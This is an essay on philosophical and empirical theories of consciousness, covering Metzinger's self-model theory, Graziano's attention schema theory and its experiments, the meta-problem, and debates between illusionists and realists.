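In *Précis* (2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger looks for the conditions a representation must meet to be conscious. Three of these conditions together give the simplest consciousness he can conceive of, which he describes as the presence of a world.

The information has to be available to many abilities at once. The informed subject can attend to the apple's red, talk about it, and reach for the apple because of it. Metzinger calls this property globality, and it closely resembles Baars's global workspace. She needn't be able to form a concept of everything she sees. She can attend to the apple's exact shade even if she couldn't pick it out from similar shades tomorrow.

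The information also has to appear as present. She experiences everything as happening now. Even when she remembers breakfast, she is having the memory now. Signals take time to cross the brain, so what seems to be happening now is already slightly in the past. Metzinger adds that a complete physical description of the universe wouldn't include which moment is now.

Finally, the representation has to be transparent, meaning that she can't attend to the earlier stages of processing that led to it. Just as you can see a garden through a clean window without noticing the glass, she sees the apple without noticing how her brain compared the signals from her cone cells.

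A system that met only these conditions would experience a single world without parts or change, from nobody's point of view. Metzinger calls this "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness" and suspects that nothing has it. For consciousness like ours, he adds conditions under which the experienced world has parts, changes over time and is centred on someone.

Chalmers can ask why a system that meets these conditions should experience anything, just as he can about the global workspace. Metzinger's theory does better on the narrower question of why experience doesn't seem to be something a brain is doing.

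### Noticing the glass

Transparency comes in degrees. According to Metzinger, the more a person can attend to the earlier stages of the process that produces a mental state, the more she recognises the state as something her mind has made. He calls a state opaque when it is recognised in this way. Deliberate thoughts are opaque, so if you conclude that you will miss your train, you know that this is only your conclusion and may be wrong. Feelings about people can switch from transparent to opaque. While you trust a friend, you may seem to see that he is reliable, but when he lets you down, you realise that this was only your view of him. Even perception can become opaque for a while, as when a street looks unreal after a car crash.

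Metzinger (2019), in *Dretske on transparency*, warns that you can be wrong about something even when a transparent state seems to put you in direct touch with it. One of his examples is people blinded by damage to the visual cortex who insist that they can see and make up descriptions of what is in front of them. This should worry anyone who thinks, as Gertler and Chalmers do, that we are directly acquainted with some of our experiences. The example isn't decisive, though, because some of these people may be having vivid mental images, and they would then be right that they are having a visual experience even though they can't see.

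Metzinger calls the limit on inward attention "autoepistemic closure" and describes it as a built-in blind spot. No amount of learning would remove the limit that McGinn proposed, but Metzinger's applies only to what we can attend to from the inside, so a person can get around it by reading neuroscience. The informed subject's screen shows many things that she can't attend to from the inside.

Reading about the brain processes that make an apple look red doesn't enable a person to attend to them. Metzinger thinks people can discover that their experience is a kind of simulation without changing how it is built, so the apple should go on looking as if it were simply there. Practice might do more, as with Churchland's conductor, who can attend to separate notes where a child hears one sound. On Metzinger's view, experience seems direct because we can't attend to the processes that produce it.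 If people could train themselves to attend to those processes, they should start to experience the redness as something their brains are making. Learning new words for the redness wouldn't have this effect.

### Being someone

Metzinger applies the same idea to the self. The brain builds a model of the whole organism, including its posture, feelings and thoughts. Because the model is transparent, the person experiences it as herself rather than as a model. Metzinger concludes that selves don't exist, and that there are only organisms, some of which experience being someone.

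Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, illustrates what a self-model is with a man called Philip, whom the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran studied. Philip had lost his left arm but still felt it, frozen in an awkward position. Ramachandran stood a mirror upright in a box and asked Philip to put his right hand on one side of it, imagine his left hand on the other, and move both. Philip saw what looked like two moving hands and felt the missing arm move, though he knew he was looking at a reflection. So what a person sees can change his model of his own body even when his beliefs stay the same.

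Metzinger rejects the self as an unchanging inner thing but accepts that we experience being a self, much as physicists rejected caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, but still accepted that things feel warm. Anyone who uses the word "self" for the whole organism can therefore accept his theory and still say that selves exist.

### If the self-model stopped being transparent

Metzinger predicts that if the informed subject could recognise her whole self-model as a model, she would no longer feel like someone. It doesn't follow that she would stop having experiences.

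Lucid dreams help to separate recognising the world as a representation from recognising the self as one. A lucid dreamer knows that she is dreaming, and can even signal to researchers during the dream by moving her eyes in a pattern agreed on beforehand. She may be standing in a street that she knows her own mind has made up, and she can still see it. So experience doesn't end when a person recognises that the world in front of her is a representation. But it still seems to her that someone real is in the street having the dream, so her self-model is still transparent.

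Some people describe spiritual experiences, some of them reached through meditation, in which there was no self and no point of view. People with severe depersonalisation, a psychiatric condition, can describe something similar. Metzinger takes these reports as evidence of consciousness without a first-person perspective. They are weaker evidence than a lucid dreamer's signals, because people normally give them after the experience. Metzinger points out that it is odd for someone to say they remember being in a state that had no self. Perhaps the person had a faint sense of self at the time and has forgotten it.

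Metzinger also imagines a lucid dreamer who realises that she is a character in the dream. Nothing would then seem real to her, including herself. He calls this state "system-consciousness" and gives two answers about whether it would be an experience. In one passage he suggests that every conscious experience may need some minimum of transparency. Later he says that we have to decide whether to call such states experiences, and that if we do, transparency isn't necessary for consciousness.

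Whether that state is an experience does not seem to be up to us. If there is something it is like to be in it, it is an experience, whatever we call it. So Metzinger's theory clearly predicts that the informed subject would lose the sense of being someone, but it makes no clear prediction about whether the redness would remain.

### A textbook with the details crossed out

Suppose a woman looks at a red apple and says that she is having an experience of red. In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, Graziano (2019) asks what information in her brain the remark is based on. Information about the colour isn't enough, because people with blindsight, which results from brain damage, can make claims about what is in front of them without reporting that they see anything. To make her remark, the woman also needs information that there is an experience in addition to the colour.

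Graziano thinks this information comes from a model of attention, which he calls the attention schema, after the body schema. You can say where your arm is with your eyes shut because your brain keeps a model of it. You can't say anything about the proteins in its muscles, because your brain doesn't need that information to move the arm. *Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) contrasts the arm with the flow of blood through the brain. As far as anyone knows, the brain keeps no model of this blood flow that people can draw on, so they know about it only from science.

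Graziano uses "attention" to mean a process in which the brain strengthens some signals at the expense of others, so that the stronger ones affect more of what the brain does. This is broader than the everyday sense of "paying attention", since a person can attend a little to several things at once. A brain can control its attention better if it has a model of it, just as it can control an arm better if it has a model of the arm.

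Now imagine a textbook chapter on attention, and cross out everything that the brain doesn't need for this job. The neurons and synapses go, and so do the names of pathways and the technical distinctions between types of attention. The result might look like this:

| Textbook | What is left |
|---|---|
| Signals about the apple grow stronger and suppress rival signals | Something in me has taken hold of the apple |
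| The brain processes these signals in more depth | The apple is vivid to me, and I understand what it is |
| The signals reach systems for action and memory | I can react to the apple and remember it later |
| This happens mainly in the cerebral cortex | The something is roughly inside me |

The right-hand column describes something that can take hold of an apple, or of the thought that 2 + 2 = 4, but has no weight, texture or moving parts. Someone whose brain described attention this way would say she had a ghostly inner awareness of things, and Graziano thinks this is why we say we have one.

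*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) separates two claims in this argument. The first is that the brain models its own attention in order to control it, and the second is that people draw on the same model when they judge that they are aware of something. You could accept the first claim and deny that modelling attention has anything to do with awareness.

Graziano says the theory doesn't explain how a brain produces experience, only how people come to claim that they have it. Illusionists, including Dennett and Frankish, have asked why he won't call himself one of them. He prefers to say that awareness, as we describe it, is a caricature of attention, because a caricature is a picture of something real. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) compare this description to a map, which helps people find their way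 even though the city isn't made of coloured lines. They still hold that the mysterious inner essence people believe in doesn't exist as such, so the disagreement with illusionists is mostly about emphasis.

### The girl who believes she is a puppy

Graziano uses a story about a girl pretending to be a puppy to explain why people who understand his theory still feel that they have a ghostly inner awareness. She barks, crawls about and says "I'm a puppy!" Her brain must contain that claim, or she couldn't make it, but it also contains a lot of information against it. Her body schema describes a human body, she can see her hands, and she remembers eating breakfast with a spoon.

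Suppose somebody could rewrite this information, giving her a puppy's body schema, changing her vision and memories to match, and removing the information that she is playing a game. She would now sincerely believe she is a puppy. You could point out that puppies don't understand English. If she is clever, she would see your point and might even agree that she must be a girl. But she would go on feeling like a puppy, because your argument wouldn't change her body schema.

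The informed subject is in a similar position. She can accept everything she reads on the screen about her attention schema, but the schema works automatically, so reading about it won't change it. She will still feel that her awareness of the red is something more than processing. So an account could leave her unsatisfied even if it is complete and true.

The comparison is limited because we can see that the girl isn't a puppy, but we can't look at the informed subject and see that she has no felt redness. The story shows how she could be stuck with a false belief about her experience, but it doesn't show that her belief is false. Whether explaining a belief in this way gives anyone a reason to drop it is a separate question.

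### Why not just an unknown weight?

The philosopher François Kammerer noticed that leaving something out is different from denying it. If a friend tells you about her new car and doesn't mention the colour, you don't conclude that it has no colour. Similarly, the attention schema leaves out what attention is made of, but it doesn't contain the information that attention is made of nothing physical. Kammerer therefore asked why people don't think of consciousness as a thing whose size and weight they don't yet know.

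Graziano answers with the example of a tap on the shoulder. Your brain registers where the tap was, how hard it was and how long it lasted, but not that it had no taste. Yet you don't think the tap had a taste that you failed to notice, because taste isn't part of your idea of a tap. Graziano thinks that weight and hardness are missing from our idea of awareness in the same way.

This explains why it sounds silly to ask how much awareness weighs. It explains less well why people resist the idea that awareness is a brain process. They readily accept that the finger that tapped them would taste salty if they licked it, but not that their awareness would look like many active neurons if someone opened their skull. Graziano could reply that we can also see and touch a finger, which fills in what the tap leaves out, whereas we know our own attention only through the schema. That would help, but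 it would mean that our sense of mystery depends on having no other way to perceive attention, as well as on what the schema omits.

### What an accurate schema would report

Reading won't change the informed subject's schema, but we can imagine a surgeon changing it directly, as somebody did to the girl in the story. Suppose the surgeon puts back all the details of attention that the schema leaves out.

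Graziano (2017), in *The Attention Schema Theory*, describes a robot with an ordinary, simplified schema. When told that it is only a computing machine, the robot finds nothing about computing in its models and replies that it is simply aware of the apple. Graziano calls it "captive to its own information" and adds that a machine with different models of itself might not claim to be conscious in the way that we do. A robot with an accurate schema would presumably reply that its signals about the apple had become stronger than its signals about the table and were now reaching its speech system. If asked whether it also had a subjective experience of the apple, it would have no information to support a "yes".

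After the operation, the informed subject should talk like this too. Her visual system would register the red as before, because the surgeon changed only her model of attention, but she would no longer say that seeing it was in any way non-physical. Graziano would say that an accurate model had replaced a simplified and distorted one. A dualist could say that she still had the experience but had lost the ability to report it. Both would expect her to say the same things, so we couldn't tell from her reports who was right.

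She might also find it harder to concentrate. A brain has to predict in a fraction of a second where its attention will go, and a report on billions of neurons would slow it down. Graziano's theory therefore gives a reason for the attention schema to be incomplete.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which sets out a way to assess whether AI systems are conscious, applies the theory to language models. If a system had a descriptive model of its own attention, it might tell a user that it seemed to have a mind that was concentrating on the user's message. On this theory it wouldn't be lying, because it would be reporting what its model contained. With an accurate model, the same system would presumably report signal strengths. So two systems could attend in exactly the same way and disagree about whether they were conscious. We could learn from their statements how each one modelled itself,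 but not much else.

### Attention without awareness

People can attend to something without being aware of it. Graziano argues that this happens when the brain directs attention but its model of attention fails. If the brain's model of the arm fails, a person can still move the arm, but unsteadily. So attention without awareness should be unsteady too.

Webb, Kean and Graziano tested this with 75 people in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention* (2016). Each person stared at the centre of a screen. On two-thirds of the trials, a white spot flashed to the left or right for about a twentieth of a second. A white ring then appeared on each side. A ring that comes straight after a spot tends to hide it, so the researchers varied the timing. People reported seeing the spot 30 percent of the time when the rings came immediately, and 80 percent of the time when they came a twentieth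 of a second later.

A tilted line then appeared in one of the rings, and people pressed a key to show which way it tilted. If the spot had drawn their attention, they would respond faster to a line on the same side than on the other, and the size of this advantage measures how much attention the spot drew. The researchers measured it at five delays, between about 165 and 590 thousandths of a second after the spot appeared, with 15 people for each delay.

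Overall, the spot drew about as much attention when people tended not to see it as when they tended to see it. But the amount of attention stayed fairly steady across the five delays when they tended to see it and fluctuated when they didn't. At one delay the hidden spot drew more attention than the visible one, so seeing the spot didn't simply make its signal stronger. In two further experiments, when people weren't aware of the spot, their attention depended more on its brightness, and they were worse at turning away from it when it didn't matter.

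The results fit Graziano's prediction, but as Webb and colleagues say, other theories might explain them. The most obvious difficulty is that the trials differed in the timing of the rings as well as in what people saw. The pattern held when the researchers kept only the trials on which people's reports matched the timing, but those trials still differed in timing. A better test would compare trials with identical timing in which people sometimes saw the spot and sometimes didn't.

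*Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention* (2016) describes a brain-scan experiment in which a stimulus drew about the same amount of attention whether or not people were aware of it, so any difference in brain activity should be related to awareness. Activity differed in networks that include the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. Damage to this area on the right side of the brain can leave a person unaware of everything to her left, although her brain still processes some of it.

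Morales and colleagues objected that the experiment hadn't matched attention properly. Graziano (2018), in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*, replied that although attention behaves differently without awareness, researchers can still roughly match the amount of it, and a mismatch probably doesn't explain the results. Even if he is right, this area's involvement in awareness is also compatible with theories that don't include attention schemas.

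Computer models give the clearest support for the idea that a model of attention helps to control it. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), Wilterson and Graziano built an artificial agent in 2021 that had to control its visual attention. It performed significantly better with a representation of its own attention, and got worse when the representation was removed. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) proposes building such a representation, called an attention schema, into a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Neither project tests whether people use their attention schema when they judge that they are aware of something.

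Graziano's theory also requires awareness and attention to go together most of the time. *Conscious experience and emotion* goes further and holds that there is no consciousness without attention, and that apparent exceptions come from confusing what a person attends to with the mechanisms that control her attention. Graziano expects some mismatches, just as people sometimes feel an arm that they have lost, and suggests that meditation, drugs and the edge of sleep may produce them. This makes the theory harder to refute, because it can explain a match as the schema working and a mismatch as an error in the schema. The theory can still be tested on how rare mismatches are. Graziano says that researchers have to use people with brain damage, or barely visible stimuli, to separate awareness from attention.

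### Machines that model themselves

Engineers have long known that a control system works better if it has a model of whatever it controls. *Attention schema theory of consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against Graziano that if such models were enough for consciousness, engineers would have been building conscious machines for forty years. The cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, may use such models too, yet its activity doesn't seem to produce any experience.

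Graziano can answer that his theory is about models of attention, while the controller in a chemical plant has a model of the plant. He also thinks people make claims about awareness because they can draw on their attention schema when they think and speak. The controller has no information on which to base such a claim, and it doesn't make one. The agent that Wilterson and Graziano built is a harder case, because it has a model of its own attention but can't talk about it. To decide whether it is conscious, we would need to know whether there is anything to consciousness besides the claim, and Graziano's theory deals only with the claim.

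Metzinger grants that many machines already model themselves. On his theory, a self-model gives a system the experience of being someone only if the model is transparent and the system meets the other conditions for having experiences. But he calls a representation "transparent" only if it is already conscious, and he himself raises the worry that this makes his account circular. So he can't use transparency to explain why a person's self-model is conscious and a machine's isn't.

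*The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness* (2025) accepts that control isn't enough for consciousness. It proposes that one part of the mind builds a model of the world and another part regulates the first. The regulating part is conscious because it also produces felt qualities and checks that the model is coherent. This rules out the plant controller, but only by stipulating that a conscious system produces felt qualities, which are what needed explaining.

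Gaps in a self-model can't be enough for consciousness either. A robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its own battery has a self-model that leaves out almost everything about the robot, and nobody expects it to feel anything or to claim that it does. Metzinger and Graziano use the gaps to explain why experience doesn't seem to be brain activity. To explain the experience itself, they have to rely on other parts of their theories, such as information available throughout the brain or signals that attention has strengthened.

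## Whether explaining the belief in consciousness explains consciousness away

People sometimes give up a belief when they learn how they came by it. If a man hears buzzing in his kitchen and thinks there is a wasp, he will drop the belief if he finds his phone vibrating on a shelf, but keep it if he finds a wasp. Either discovery explains why he believed it. The account on the informed subject's screen explains why she believes there is something it is like to see the apple, so she needs to know whether that explanation gives her a reason to drop the belief, as the phone does, or to keep it, as the wasp does.

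### Why consciousness seems hard to explain

The meta-problem is to explain why people think consciousness is hard to explain. Chalmers counts it among the easy problems, because saying "I don't see how a brain could produce *this*" is behaviour, and scientists can look for the mechanism behind it. The explanation mustn't appeal to consciousness. Otherwise we could say that people find consciousness puzzling because they have noticed that it is, which may be true but doesn't explain how they came to say so.

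Chalmers tests nearly every proposed solution by asking whether it would make beliefs seem as mysterious as experiences. If it would, it leaves something out. People know both by introspection. You can tell at once that you believe Canberra is in Australia, but you probably don't think it's impossible for a brain to hold that belief.

In 1968, D. M. Armstrong compared introspection to a stage illusion. A sheet covers a woman's head, and because the audience doesn't see that she has a head, she seems to them to have none. Armstrong thought that we make the same mistake about our minds. We don't notice that an experience is a brain process, so it seems to us not to be one.

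We don't normally make this mistake. If a tall man at a concert blocks your view of a woman's head, you don't take her to be headless. Most people have no idea what goes on inside their computers, but they don't suspect that it's anything non-physical. Beliefs don't seem physical when we introspect them, yet they don't strike us as *non*-physical in the way that experiences do. So Armstrong still has to explain why introspecting experience produces an illusion, as the stage trick does, when these other cases don't.

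Chalmers himself proposed early on that we have no further evidence for our reports about experience. Suppose a computer with a camera says there is something green in front of it. If you ask why, it can answer that it is representing something green. If you ask why it says *that*, it may have nothing to add, because it has no access to the process that put it in that state. A system like this would treat its inner states as basic facts about itself. But you also have no further evidence that you believe Canberra is in Australia, so this proposal fails the test too.

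A more promising idea starts from colour. Your visual system needs to keep track of which surfaces reflect light in similar ways, but it has no information about their chemistry. It can give each surface a position on three scales, red to green, blue to yellow, and dark to light, and treat surfaces with the same position as sharing a quality. This is simpler than recording the similarities between every pair of surfaces. Nothing in the surface itself has to match the quality. The philosopher Richard Hall calls such qualities "dummy properties". They seem simple and unlike anything in physics because the scales carry no information about physics.

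Introspection might label our inner states in the same way. This account handles beliefs better, because your brain can represent that you believe Canberra is in Australia without inventing a quality. It needs only to represent believing and to represent that Canberra is in Australia. But many philosophers, including Jackson in his later work, think that introspection finds no extra quality in an experience of green, only awareness of the colour green. Chalmers therefore suggests that introspection also simplifies the relation between a person and what she sees. A long chain of causes connects the informed subject's brain to the apple, and her brain may represent this chain as plain "awareness" of the apple. Graziano's attention schema theory is of this kind.

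None of these proposals explains why people resist the conclusion so strongly. Many people can accept that the redness they see isn't really on the apple's skin. Hardly anyone can accept that it isn't in their experience either. Kammerer has suggested a reason, which goes like this:

1. We are born with a rough theory of illusions. It implies that to have an illusion of something is to be in the mental state you would be in if you really perceived it, when the thing isn't there.
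2. If you really perceive a pain of your own, you are in pain.
3. So to have an illusion of pain, you would have to be in the state you are in when you are in pain.
4. But then you would be in pain, and it wouldn't be an illusion.

If Kammerer is right, the idea that our experiences are illusions will seem contradictory to us whether or not it is true, because the apparent contradiction comes from the rough theory. Chalmers objects that people are just as unwilling to accept that they have no experiences, a claim that doesn't mention illusions.

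### A program that can't say what red is

One way to test such ideas is to build them into a machine. The programmer Buck Shlegeris wrote a small program for this purpose, and Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organisation, published a report on it by Luke Muehlhauser.

The program stores each colour that it "experiences" as a number from 0 to 255. The number 20 stands for a certain red and 21 for a very similar shade. A theorem prover, which works out what follows from a list of statements, answers the user's questions. It receives the size of the difference between any two numbers, but not the numbers themselves or any information about why they are missing.

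Suppose the program has stored 20, 24 and 120. The theorem prover gets the differences 4, 100 and 96, and the conversation goes as follows:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the first colour the same as the second? | No |
| Is the first colour more like the second or the third? | The second |
| Is the first colour 20? | I don't know |

The stored numbers could have been 30, 34 and 130, or 235, 231 and 135, and the differences between them would have been the same. So another program may treat the same colours as alike but store them under different numbers. When Shlegeris's program is told that other programs like it exist, it concludes that swapped colours are possible. People who wonder whether strawberries look to others the way cucumbers look to them are in a similar position.

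The program also answers that it can be wrong about the world but not about what it has experienced. Shlegeris got this answer by building Kammerer's rough theory of illusions into the program.

Muehlhauser didn't think the program came close to being conscious. The hope was that programmers could keep adding features until critics struggled to name anything about human consciousness it didn't imitate. But Open Philanthropy decided not to continue. Turning a theory into code had clarified the theory less often than Muehlhauser expected, and an explanation of a program with ten mechanisms would have been too long for most people to read. Shlegeris also found that the logic he was using couldn't directly express Armstrong's step from not noticing that something is physical to noticing that it isn't.

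Muehlhauser and Shlegeris didn't give the theorem prover the stored numbers. If a user added the statement that the first colour is 20, the program could probably answer the third question in the table and work out that the second colour, which differs from the first by 4, is either 16 or 24. If the user then added that the third colour is 120, the second would have to be 24, because 16 is too far from 120. In this way, the numbers of any two different colours are enough to fix all the others.

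The program would still allow that another program might store strawberries under a different number, but it could now find out by asking. It would still answer that it can't be wrong about its own experiences, because that answer comes from the theory Shlegeris built in, not from the missing numbers. If it also had a description of its own design, it could work out that a fault between the memory and the theorem prover would give it false information about the colours it had stored. That would contradict the built-in theory, and because a theorem prover can derive anything from a contradiction, the program would become useless unless somebody removed one of the two.

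The informed subject is already in the position of a program that has access to its numbers. Her screen shows how strongly each of her colour-sensitive cells is responding, but she can't use those figures to say what red is like, and she can still wonder whether someone with the same figures sees the apple as she does. An illusionist can say that she has only read the figures, and that her introspective system still uses the same simple labels. Chalmers can say that what she couldn't put into words was never a number. The program shows how a system could be unable to describe its colours and could think that they might be swapped, but not why anyone would still be puzzled after getting the missing information.

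### What people outside philosophy think

All these proposals are meant to explain why people find consciousness puzzling, but perhaps most people don't. Chalmers assumes they do, but says researchers should check.

In 2018 Gottlieb and Lombrozo asked people whether science would one day fully explain various things. People were more doubtful about things that involve subjective experience. However, as Díaz explains in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Sytsma and Ozdemir noticed that on average people still thought science would fully explain nearly all of them. In *No Problem* (2019), which includes a cross-cultural study, they argue that most people don't have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. An earlier study by Sytsma and Machery found that philosophers mostly denied that a robot could see red or feel pain, while other people tended to deny only the pain.

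Díaz therefore asked people about pain in four online surveys. In the first, 58 people read that a certain kind of pain always goes with activity in a certain part of the brain, and that water always consists of H2O. They then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). For pain, 81 percent agreed at least slightly that the brain activity fully explains its properties, and 79 percent agreed that the feeling of pain is just that activity. The average ratings for pain and water were not significantly different. In a second survey of 64 people, the shares who agreed about pain were almost the same, even though some participants read nothing about the science first. This time, however, people agreed more readily about water than about pain.

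Díaz then tried to bring out the puzzle by having another 60 people read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that the relation between them is controversial. Agreement fell to 47 percent for the explanation and 57 percent for the identity. Of the 26 people who rejected the identity, 15 gave reasons such as that pain is more than brain activity, and 15 said the science was still too undeveloped (four gave both kinds of answer). The people who sorted these answers often disagreed, so the split is approximate.

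In the last survey, 41 percent of the 119 people leaned toward seeing a gap between pain and the brain, and 48 percent leaned the other way. People who thought the science was good and fairly complete were less likely to see a gap. How reflective they were and how much they attended to their inner lives made no significant difference. Díaz takes this as a sign that consciousness poses no hard problem, and that people are only unsure about the science.

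That conclusion goes further than the evidence. To measure how much people attend to their inner lives, Díaz asked them to rate statements such as "I can feel close to someone, even in moments of silence". Their ratings reflect something about their emotional lives, but not how carefully they attend to what pain feels like. People who already think that pain is more than brain activity may judge the science incomplete for that reason. People can also agree that pain is brain activity and still find this baffling, as type-B materialists do. Still, the surveys are good evidence that many people will accept that pain is brain activity if nobody tells them the claim is controversial.

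Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, tested how people react to Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. Berent thinks the reaction comes from two habits of thought. One is intuitive dualism, which is thinking of minds, and knowledge in particular, as separate from bodies. The other is thinking that living things have a hidden essence in their bodies, and that a change matters if it affects this essence. Seeing seems to involve the body more than knowing does, so Mary's first sight of a red rose should seem to change her deeply.

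In each experiment, people gave ratings from 1 to 7. One group of 25 compared Mary with Jack, an expert billiards player who takes a crash course in the physics of moving balls. They thought seeing colour would transform Mary, physics wouldn't transform Jack, and Mary's new experience was more likely to show up in a brain scan. Results were similar when 57 people compared Mary with Susan, a painter who takes a course on the science of colour. In another study, 29 people compared Mary seeing the rose clearly with Mary seeing it in a flash too brief for her to notice. They expected only the clear view to transform her and to show up in her brain. In a fourth study, of 56 people, those who found Mary's experience more transformative were also more likely to expect it to show up in her brain, with a correlation of 0.63. When 28 people considered artificial intelligence in place of Mary and Jack,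 they didn't think either change would be transformative.

Berent argues that if people sensed that experience isn't physical, they should have expected Mary's new experience to leave less trace in her brain, not more. But a dualist like Chalmers also expects her brain to change when she sees red, since he thinks laws connect experiences to brain states. So someone could expect a change on the scan and still think the scan leaves out how the rose looks to her. Berent grants that these predictions go beyond anything Chalmers wrote, and accepts in *Consciousness isn't "hard"* (2024) that the results can't tell us whether consciousness itself is an illusion.

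### Debunking the belief

Suppose that scientists do explain why people believe in felt redness. Chalmers sets out an argument that they should then stop believing in it:

1. Some correct explanation of why we hold our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, we are not justified in holding those beliefs.
3. So we are not justified in what we believe about consciousness.

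People have used similar arguments against belief in gods and in objective moral truths. The man in the kitchen reasons the same way when he finds his phone, because he can now explain the buzzing without a wasp.

One of Chalmers's replies is that the explanation may cover only what we are inclined to say. If the redness is part of the informed subject's belief about it, as he holds, nobody could fully explain the belief without explaining the redness too. Another reply is that her belief can be justified without a causal connection to the redness, because she is directly acquainted with it. Both replies depend on the idea of acquaintance, which illusionists reject.

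His remaining reply doesn't. An explanation can be "independent" of a thing because it never mentions the thing, or because the thing plays no part in it. Physicists could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing particles and light, without using the word "table". You would still be right to believe in the table, since the particles they described make it up. So the absence of the word "experience" from the explanation doesn't show that experience is absent too.

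An identity theorist would say exactly this about the screen. If the redness is one of the processes that make the informed subject call the apple red, her explanation is like the one in the wasp case, although the screen shows the redness under another name. The debunking argument is a bigger threat to people who think redness is something beyond these processes and has no effects.

Chalmers thinks they also face a second argument, which is harder to answer. It is about our inclination to say things about consciousness, and doesn't mention whether our beliefs are justified:

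1. There is an explanation of these inclinations that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, and if what we are inclined to say is correct, it is correct by coincidence.
3. It isn't correct by coincidence.
4. So what we are inclined to say is not correct.

If a doorbell rang on a timer and a visitor turned up every time, you would want to know why. A dualist can explain the similar match between experiences and brain states by a law of nature that connects them. But then we seem lucky to have this law and not one that gives us pleasure whenever we complain of pain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, objected in 2008 that on this view Chalmers's body writes papers about consciousness that happen to be right by a separate miracle.

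Chalmers is attracted to the idea that experience carries out the processes behind our reports, as neurons carry out a computation that we can describe without mentioning neurons. Experience would then be a cause of what we say about it, so we would not be right merely by luck. Some luck would remain if something else could have done the same job, but that may be harmless. When you see a real table, you are right to believe in it even though a hologram could have given you the same belief. Chalmers admits that nobody has shown how experience could play exactly this role.

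### Arrow B

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) approaches the same difficulty through the brain. Neuroscientists can explain in outline why a man called Bob says, "There's an apple in front of me. It's red." Light from the apple reaches his eyes, and his visual system builds a simplified description of the apple. This description influences brain areas that deal with concepts, which influence the areas that control speech.

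Then Bob adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. To say this, he must have information to that effect in his brain, and something must have put it there. Theories of consciousness usually try to explain how neurons produce a feeling, a step Graziano calls Arrow A. Arrow B is the feeling's effect on the neurons. Without Arrow B, a brain might produce an experience that Bob could never mention.

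Having an experience would not by itself explain why Bob reports one. As the example of blood flow in the brain showed, he can report only what his brain has turned into information that he can use. The cells at the back of his eye turn light into signals, and Arrow B would require cells that turn feelings into signals. Nobody has found such cells, which Graziano calls "consciousness Geiger counters". He insists that they would have to respond to the feeling itself, not to the electrical or chemical activity that produces it.

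Graziano applies this to Baars's global workspace theory. The spread of information about the apple through Bob's brain explains how he can say that the apple is red, but not where he got the information that he is experiencing it. Graziano would add to the workspace a simplified model of what the workspace itself is doing. The model could be useful because what enters the workspace largely determines what Bob does next.

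Graziano's question about Arrow B is close to Kim's exclusion argument. Kim asks what a feeling could cause if neurons already cause everything Bob says, and Graziano asks how a feeling could affect the neurons at all. Both questions are hard for a dualist. But if the feeling is activity in certain neurons, other neurons can respond to it as they respond to any activity. Graziano rules this out by requiring cells that detect the feeling and not the mechanism, which already assumes that the two are different. So an identity theorist can accept most of what he says about Bob's brain and deny that an arrow is missing.

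Graziano also argues that even if Arrow B existed, Bob would know his experience only through his brain's model of it, and such models are always simplified. This is a good reason to expect mistakes about what experience is like, but not to conclude that there is no experience. Graziano doubts that the model describes nothing. Evolution is unlikely to have shaped brains to spend energy modelling something that doesn't exist, and as far as anyone knows, people in almost every culture have a similar model. A stricter illusionist can reply that a fiction may be useful, but would then have to explain what it is useful for.

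### Strong and weak illusionism

Strong illusionists say that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, while weak illusionists say that it exists but lacks some features it seems to have, such as being simple or non-physical. Chalmers thinks some weak illusionism is almost certainly true, since people overestimate how much of what they see looks sharp. But he argues that it does little to remove the hard problem. If the informed subject learns that her experience of red is physical and complicated, she can still ask why there is something it is like to have it.

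Only strong illusionism removes that question, and Chalmers has said that if he were a materialist he would be an illusionist. His argument against it is short:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Frankish denies that illusionists have to accept the second premise. When Hippocrates proposed that epilepsy, the "sacred disease", didn't come from the gods, he wasn't denying that people had seizures. If someone punches Frankish on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and has learned to call "pain". Illusionists and their opponents agree that this state exists, but disagree about whether it has a private quality that only the sufferer can know and that no description of what the state does could capture. Frankish says it doesn't, and that we believe it does because of how the brain monitors its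 own reactions.

The philosopher Galen Strawson complains that this keeps the word "consciousness" but changes its meaning. Chalmers makes a similar point about pain. If "feeling pain" means reacting in certain ways, Frankish can agree that people feel pain, but that isn't the sense in which it seemed obvious that they do.

The informed subject faced the same choice when she compared her beliefs about redness with a witness's report. If the private quality is a detail, like the colour of the thief's coat, then Frankish has told us what pain is. But if it is the main thing people meant by "pain", as the theft is the main thing the witness reported, he has denied that pain exists. His comparison with epilepsy would settle whether the quality is a detail only if people had believed in seizures partly because they were directly aware of a god.

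Chalmers imagines the argument continuing. The illusionist points out that illusionism predicts people will find it obvious that they feel pain. The realist agrees, but says her evidence is the pain, not the fact that she finds it obvious. The illusionist doesn't accept that as evidence. Chalmers sides with the realist, but admits the illusionist has the more interesting part in the conversation.

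### Whether an illusion needs an experience

A common objection is that illusionism refutes itself. When a traveller sees a mirage, there is no water, but the traveller still has an experience of seeming to see it. If consciousness were an illusion, that illusion would likewise be an experience.

Chalmers rejects this objection, although he thinks illusionism is false. People can say that their whole desk looks sharp because they judge that they experience sharpness all over it, even if they don't. A strong illusionist can say the same about every experience. Frankish similarly says that you are under the illusion of perceiving something if you react as you would if you really perceived it, which includes being disposed to believe that it is real.

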